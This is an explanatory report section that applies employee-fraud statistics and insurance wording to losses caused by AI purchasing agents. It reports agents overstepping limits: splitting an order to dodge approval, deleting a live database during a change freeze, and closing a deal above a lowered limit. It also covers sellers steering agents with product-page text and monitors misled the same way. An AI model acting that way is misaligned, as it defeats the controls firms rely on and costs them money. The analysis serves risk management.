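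A search found no published loss rate for agents in real use, whether in shops, company purchasing or payment networks. Some networks or firms may have unpublished figures.

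## Which lessons from employees carry over to agents

A firm that wants to budget for losses caused by spending agents has no loss rate for them, so it may use the figures for employees. How well those figures fit depends on how the agent lost the money.

### Four kinds of loss

Suppose the furniture maker's agent can order goods and pay invoices of up to $5,000 without approval. The firm could lose money through it in four ways:

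- **Theft through the agent.** The facilities manager tells it to pay his shell company $4,800 a month for site inspections.
- **Deception by a seller.** A toner supplier fills its product page with text that steers the agent towards an overpriced cartridge.
- **Rule-breaking.** The agent needs $7,000 worth of hinges by Friday, so it places two orders of $3,500 and avoids the manager's approval.
- **Error.** The agent pays an invoice twice.

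ACFE's definition of occupational fraud requires someone to misuse the employer's resources deliberately, and to do so for personal enrichment. Only theft through the agent meets it:

| Kind of loss | Does an employee misuse resources deliberately? | Who gains? | Place on the Fraud Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft through the agent | Yes | The employee | The same as without an agent (here, a shell company scheme) |
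| Deception by a seller | No | The seller | None, unless an employee helps |
| Rule-breaking | No | Often the firm itself | None |
| Error | No | Nobody, or a lucky supplier | None |

A buyer who splits an order to meet a deadline, and gains nothing from it, has broken a rule but hasn't committed occupational fraud. We can therefore leave this kind of rule-breaking by an agent off the fraud tree without settling whether an AI model can do anything "deliberately".

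In the clearest recorded case of rule-breaking by an agent, in July 2025, the agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, although it had acknowledged the instruction to leave the database alone. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which cites the case, points out that no software enforced the freeze. An agent could likewise exceed a spending limit that exists only in its instructions.

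Records may not show which kind of loss occurred. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) cites measurements showing that a merchant's text can steer an agent's choice even when the purchase is validly signed. In the firm's books, that purchase would look much like an honest mistake. Employees who steal through an agent may also be able to blame it for the payment, which is another reason to keep a record of its instructions.

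### A purchase above the limit

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, give a hypothetical example of a loss of control in which nobody is dishonest. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and the negotiation takes a few days. Partway through, the manager realises he meant to authorise $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes the deal at a price above $10,000.

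The company may not have lost any money, if the hardware is worth the price, but the agent exceeded its authority because of how the company had built its access check. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily have helped. A human buyer could make the same mistake by missing an email, and either way an examiner filling in ACFE's questionnaire would have no perpetrator to describe.

Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent confirm its authority just before it commits, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. Otherwise the company has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

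Several agents can exceed a limit together even if each one obeys it. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a firm wants one item, two agents each have permission to buy one, and the firm ends up with two. A single agent can also buy two if it repeats a purchase after a timeout and the first order had already gone through. The remedy is to reserve part of the permitted quantity before each purchase, so that no other agent can use it, and to check whether anyone has revoked the permission in the meantime.

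### Motive and the fraud triangle

The usual explanation of why employees steal is the fraud triangle, which grew out of the criminologist Donald Cressey's interviews with imprisoned embezzlers. It has three parts. Pressure is a need for money, often one the person feels unable to discuss with anyone. Opportunity is a chance to take the money without getting caught. Rationalisation is a story that lets the thief still feel honest, such as "I'm only borrowing it". A buyer who has gambling debts, can approve her own invoices and thinks the firm underpays her has all three.

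ACFE's 2026 data contain signs of pressure on perpetrators. Examiners said that 39% were living beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. Before or during the fraud, 45% had trouble at work, such as fear of losing their job or a refused promotion. As with the other red flags, the data include no comparison group of honest employees.

An AI agent has no personal debts and no use for a new car, so it lacks these motives for fraud. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that human agents often do harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often do it because they can't carry out an unfamiliar task. He quotes the lawyers Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". Programming an agent to care about its own resources might make it respond to pay and fines, but it would also create the conflict of interest that makes human agents risky.

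Pressure from within the organisation may carry over better. Examiners reported excessive pressure of this kind in 16% of financial statement frauds, compared with 5% of all cases. These perpetrators may have falsified the accounts to meet a target. In the toner experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, agents followed a purchasing rule much less often when told that a purchase was urgent. The similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't show that pressure works by the same mechanism in managers and language models.

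The lesson about opportunity applies to agents almost unchanged. An agent that can both add suppliers and pay them is as much of a risk as a clerk with the same access, and requiring a second approval helps in both cases.

Rationalisation is the hardest part to test. Agents often write explanations for breaking a rule, and some read like excuses, but there is no good evidence that an agent would have complied if it could not have produced one.

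Kolt's contrast between disloyalty and incompetence may also become less useful as models improve. He wrote in early 2025, and by 2026 five of the 12 models in Agent Money Benchmark made no payment or budget errors. If simple errors become rare, deception and rule-breaking will probably account for a larger share of losses.

### Dismissal as a deterrent

Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators in ACFE's 2026 edition, including 75% of ordinary employees and 52% of owners and executives. Twelve percent of owners and executives received no punishment. Employers referred 54% of cases to law enforcement.

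These figures suggest that dismissal can prevent fraud by removing people who would commit it again, even if it doesn't deter anyone else. About 14% of perpetrators had already faced punishment or dismissal for fraud, and in roughly two thirds of those cases the current victim had imposed it, alone or as well as a previous employer. So in about 9% of all cases, the victim had already disciplined the same person for fraud-related conduct, and keeping that person out would have prevented the later fraud. The figures don't show how well the threat of dismissal deters fraud, because they cover only people who committed it.

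A firm can remove an agent by cancelling its payment card, but this achieves little if the firm then installs another copy of the same model with the same instructions. If the firm finds and fixes the flaw, however, it can correct every copy at once, which no employer can do with its staff.

Kolt doubts that fines or imprisonment could deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom. The toner experiment is consistent with that doubt. The threat of a large and likely fine restored full compliance in one model, but the firm would have paid the fine. The model's choices are what we'd expect from an employee who weighs the firm's costs but doesn't fear personal punishment.

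Punishment could still influence the people behind the agent, such as the manager who sets its limits or the company that sells it. Kolt cites an argument that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage.

### Colleagues, accomplices and sellers

Tips from employees uncovered about 24% of the frauds in the 2026 edition. If an agent replaces both the buyer and the clerk who pays the invoices, fewer people will be able to notice something odd. In the detection model from the section on duration, losing those tips without replacing them would lengthen the median scheme from 12 months to about 16. This estimate is a conjecture about fraud by employees in a more automated office, as there are no comparable data on agents.

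Customers and suppliers could still complain, and a firm can keep a much fuller record of an agent's work than of a human buyer's phone calls. Kolt also discusses using AI agents to monitor other agents, but warns that the monitors have the same weaknesses. A monitor built on the same model as the purchasing agent might be misled by the same product page. A simple rule against duplicate payments avoids that problem but can't detect an inflated price.

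Bribery also works differently with agents. When employees colluded with a vendor, the median loss was $240,000, compared with $200,000 when they colluded with other employees. In the earlier example, a hinge supplier overcharged by 30 cents and gave the buyer 10 cents of it. If the supplier can steer an agent with a few lines of text, it keeps all 30 cents and has no accomplice who might confess. It can also try the same text on every customer that uses the agent. Sellers may therefore try this far more often than bribery, even if each attempt is less likely to work.

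Prices can also rise without any seller targeting the buyer. Reid and colleagues describe how sellers' pricing agents might learn that rivals always match a price cut, and stop cutting prices. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing. That software didn't use language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that do. But comparing three quotes wouldn't protect a purchasing agent in such a market, because all three would be high.

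### Trust that grows with tenure

Median losses rise with the perpetrator's length of service. ACFE reports a median loss of $50,000 for people with less than a year's service, $100,000 for one to five years, $138,000 for six to ten, and $200,000 for more than ten. Long-serving employees may be trusted more, but they also tend to hold more senior jobs and have had more time to steal.

Firms may come to trust agents in the same way. Suppose the furniture maker raises its agent's limit from $500 to $5,000 after six months without a problem. The clean record is evidence that the agent can handle small orders from the usual suppliers, but it is weaker evidence for $5,000 orders, where a dishonest seller has more to gain.

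The record may also come from a different model. When the provider updates the model, the firm in effect gets a new buyer with the old one's spending limit. The new version may be better, as Claude Fable 5.1's successor was on the payment benchmark, but the firm won't know until it tests that version on its own purchases.

### Getting the money back

Of the victims in the 2026 edition, 56% recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of the loss and 15% recovered all of it. 25% sued the perpetrator, and 82% of those suits ended in a settlement or a judgment for the victim. Victims probably sue mainly when the perpetrator has assets to recover, so the other 75% would likely have succeeded less often.

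An agent has no savings or house from which a firm could recover its losses, but the firm may be able to get the money back from whoever was paid. If the agent pays an honest supplier twice, a phone call may be enough to get the second payment back, so firms might well recover more from errors than they do from theft. A seller who set out to deceive the agent is more likely to have disappeared. When the purchase was genuine but exceeded the agent's authority, the seller may already have shipped the goods or hired subcontractors, which is why Reid and colleagues recommend a delay before deals become final. Nobody seems to have published a recovery rate for agents.

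### A worked comparison

An expense scheme that costs $1,900 a month and lasts 18 months costs the firm about $34,000. For the agent we have to assume the numbers. Suppose it spends $10,000 a day and loses 1% of that. It then loses $100 a day, or $3,000 in 30 days, and twenty copies with the same flaw lose $60,000. The formula is

loss = daily spending per copy × share lost × days until the firm stops it × number of copies

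The table starts from one agent that loses 1% for 30 days, and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $3,000 |
| The firm stops it after 1 day | $100 |
| The firm stops it after 18 months (540 days) | $54,000 |
| It loses 0.1% | $300 |
| It loses 10% | $30,000 |
| 20 copies | $60,000 |
| 100 copies | $300,000 |

Doubling any of the three doubles the loss, so which matters most depends on how far each can plausibly vary. Delay has the widest range here, because a firm might notice a flaw the next day or only after 540 days, the time it takes to discover an expense scheme. Delay is also the easiest of the three for the firm to change.

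The number of copies is a little misleading because each copy has its own budget. Twenty copies spend $200,000 a day, so a $60,000 loss is still 1% of their monthly spending. If they shared the original $10,000 a day, they would lose $3,000 a month in total. But copies increase the loss from each day of delay. One agent would take 342 days to lose as much as the expense scheme, while twenty copies would lose that much in 18 days.

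The danger of running many copies of an agent depends on whether checking keeps up with the number of payments. Suppose each payment is for $100, one payment in a hundred is a total loss, and a clerk checks one randomly chosen payment a day. If one agent makes 100 payments a day, she will find a bad one after 100 days on average, by which time the firm has lost $10,000. With twenty copies and still one check a day, she also takes 100 days on average, but the firm loses $200,000. If the firm instead checks 1% of all payments, she examines 20 a day and finds a bad one after five days on average. The loss is then $10,000 again, provided the firm fixes every copy once she finds the problem.

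Using copies of one model also makes losses more likely to happen at the same time. If a model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that wastes 20% of its spending, the average loss is 1%, as before. A firm that runs twenty copies of that model has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing $40,000 a day. With twenty unrelated models, the average loss would still be $2,000 a day, but it would be almost impossible for all twenty to fail on the same day. Employees are more like the unrelated models, since twenty of them seldom start padding their mileage claims in the same way at the same time.

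Another weakness of the comparison with the expense scheme is that the $34,000 is the loss from someone an examiner has already identified as a thief, while the agent's $3,000 is what the firm expects to lose from an ordinary agent. If one employee in 50 ran such a scheme, the average cost per employee would be $38 a month. The agent would look far worse by that measure, but it also spends $300,000 a month, much more than most employees claim in expenses.

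### What crime insurance covers

Firms can buy crime insurance, also called fidelity insurance, against theft by employees. The standard cover pays when an employee unlawfully takes money or property, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial Crime Coverage Form* (2018). Older forms covered "employee dishonesty", and the switch to "theft" may have narrowed the cover, according to Malecki's *Definition of insured can be modified*. In 2022 the relevant section of the standard forms was renamed "Fidelity", but employee theft remains one of its three parts, according to IRMI's *Need To Know Major Changes to the ISO Commercial Crime Program*.

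Theft through an agent seems to fit this wording, because an employee took the money and only used the agent to do it. Errors fit it badly, since fidelity insurers often refuse to pay for negligence, mistakes or errors of judgment even when a human employee made them, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Some courts have found the relevant wording ambiguous and read it in the policyholder's favour, so a claim could still succeed. Lion Specialty's insurance newsletter *Your Crime Insurance Dishonest Act Definition Requires a Human Perpetrator* argues that most definitions of a dishonest act assume that a person committed it, which would be a further problem for claims where an agent breaks a rule.

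Some crime policies also cover deception by outsiders. Beazley's *Fidelity and Crime* describes cover for money that a firm transfers on fraudulent instructions from someone posing as a vendor, client or authorised employee. That would apply if an impostor sent the agent new bank details. It would less clearly apply if a real supplier misled the agent with its own product page, since that supplier isn't pretending to be anyone else.

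Cyber insurance may not fill the gap. Morgan Lewis's *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that cyber cover often depends on terms such as "unauthorized access", but an agent may already have valid credentials. An expensive decision within the agent's authority may look more like an operational or professional-liability loss. Fenwick, another law firm, warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover separately in each type of policy, which could leave some losses with no cover. Thomas Bentz, an insurance lawyer quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, says that where AI claims fit is "still kind of being figured out".

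Insurers also have little claims data for setting prices, and Morgan Lewis points out that one shared platform could cause claims at many firms at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers can expect a few separate claims for employee theft each month. If half of those customers use the same purchasing agent, a single flaw could produce 500 claims in a week. Even if agents and employees caused the same average loss, the insurer would need larger reserves for the agents.

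### Are employees a sensible starting point?

One view is that a firm should start with what it knows about employees and adjust from there. A search found nobody who applies ACFE's figures to agents this way. The nearest supporters of the comparison are lawyers. Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Deepfakes and Coverage Drift* (2025) advises that when an AI tool acts as an agent dealing with customers, insurance should treat its outputs as the acts of an insured "employee" or "vendor". Legal scholars have also used the comparison, including Mihailis Diamantis in *Employed Algorithms* and Anat Lior, who applies the rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do at work. These lawyers and scholars address who should pay for a loss, and the answer could be the same for employees and agents even if agents lost ten times as much.

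There is still a reasonable practical case for comparing agents with employees. A firm has to set spending limits before it has its own data on agents. Agents use the same payment routines as employees, so the Fraud Tree is a useful list of places where a firm can lose money. The employee figures also come from real losses, while most evidence on agents comes from simulations.

Kolt makes the clearest case for the opposing view, arguing that pay, monitoring and punishment evolved to govern people and may not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. His argument is legal and theoretical, and he doesn't measure losses. It implies that the employee figures reflect motives and deterrents that agents lack, so there is no reason to expect similar figures for agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review, reports that some legal scholars think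 the law itself needs to change before it can deal with AI agents. Measuring agents' failures directly is also difficult. Reid and colleagues say that researchers often disagree about how to characterise the failures of even a single agent, or how to estimate how often they occur.

The practical case would have a gap even if Kolt were wrong. ACFE's figures aren't rates, so even a firm that fully accepts the comparison between employees and agents can't use them for a starting estimate. Button and colleagues' audits of randomly selected payments would be a better source because they count honest errors as well as fraud, but most of those payments came from large public bodies.

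For ordinary purchases, the choice of starting estimate soon stops mattering. Suppose one firm guesses that 5% of its agent's payments will be wrong, another guesses 1%, and each gives its guess as much weight as 20 checked payments. Each then checks 300 payments and finds three wrong. The new estimates are

(0.05 × 20 + 3) ÷ 320 = 1.25% and (0.01 × 20 + 3) ÷ 320 = 1.0%

The firms started out disagreeing by a factor of five, and a few days of checking has nearly settled the matter.

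A firm can learn almost nothing from 300 checks about a very large loss that happens once in 10,000 payments. In employee fraud, a minority of very large cases accounted for most of the money lost. Agents' losses may be just as uneven, though nobody has the data to show it. A firm can still limit the damage by capping the combined daily spending of all copies of the agent, even if it doesn't know how often such losses would happen.
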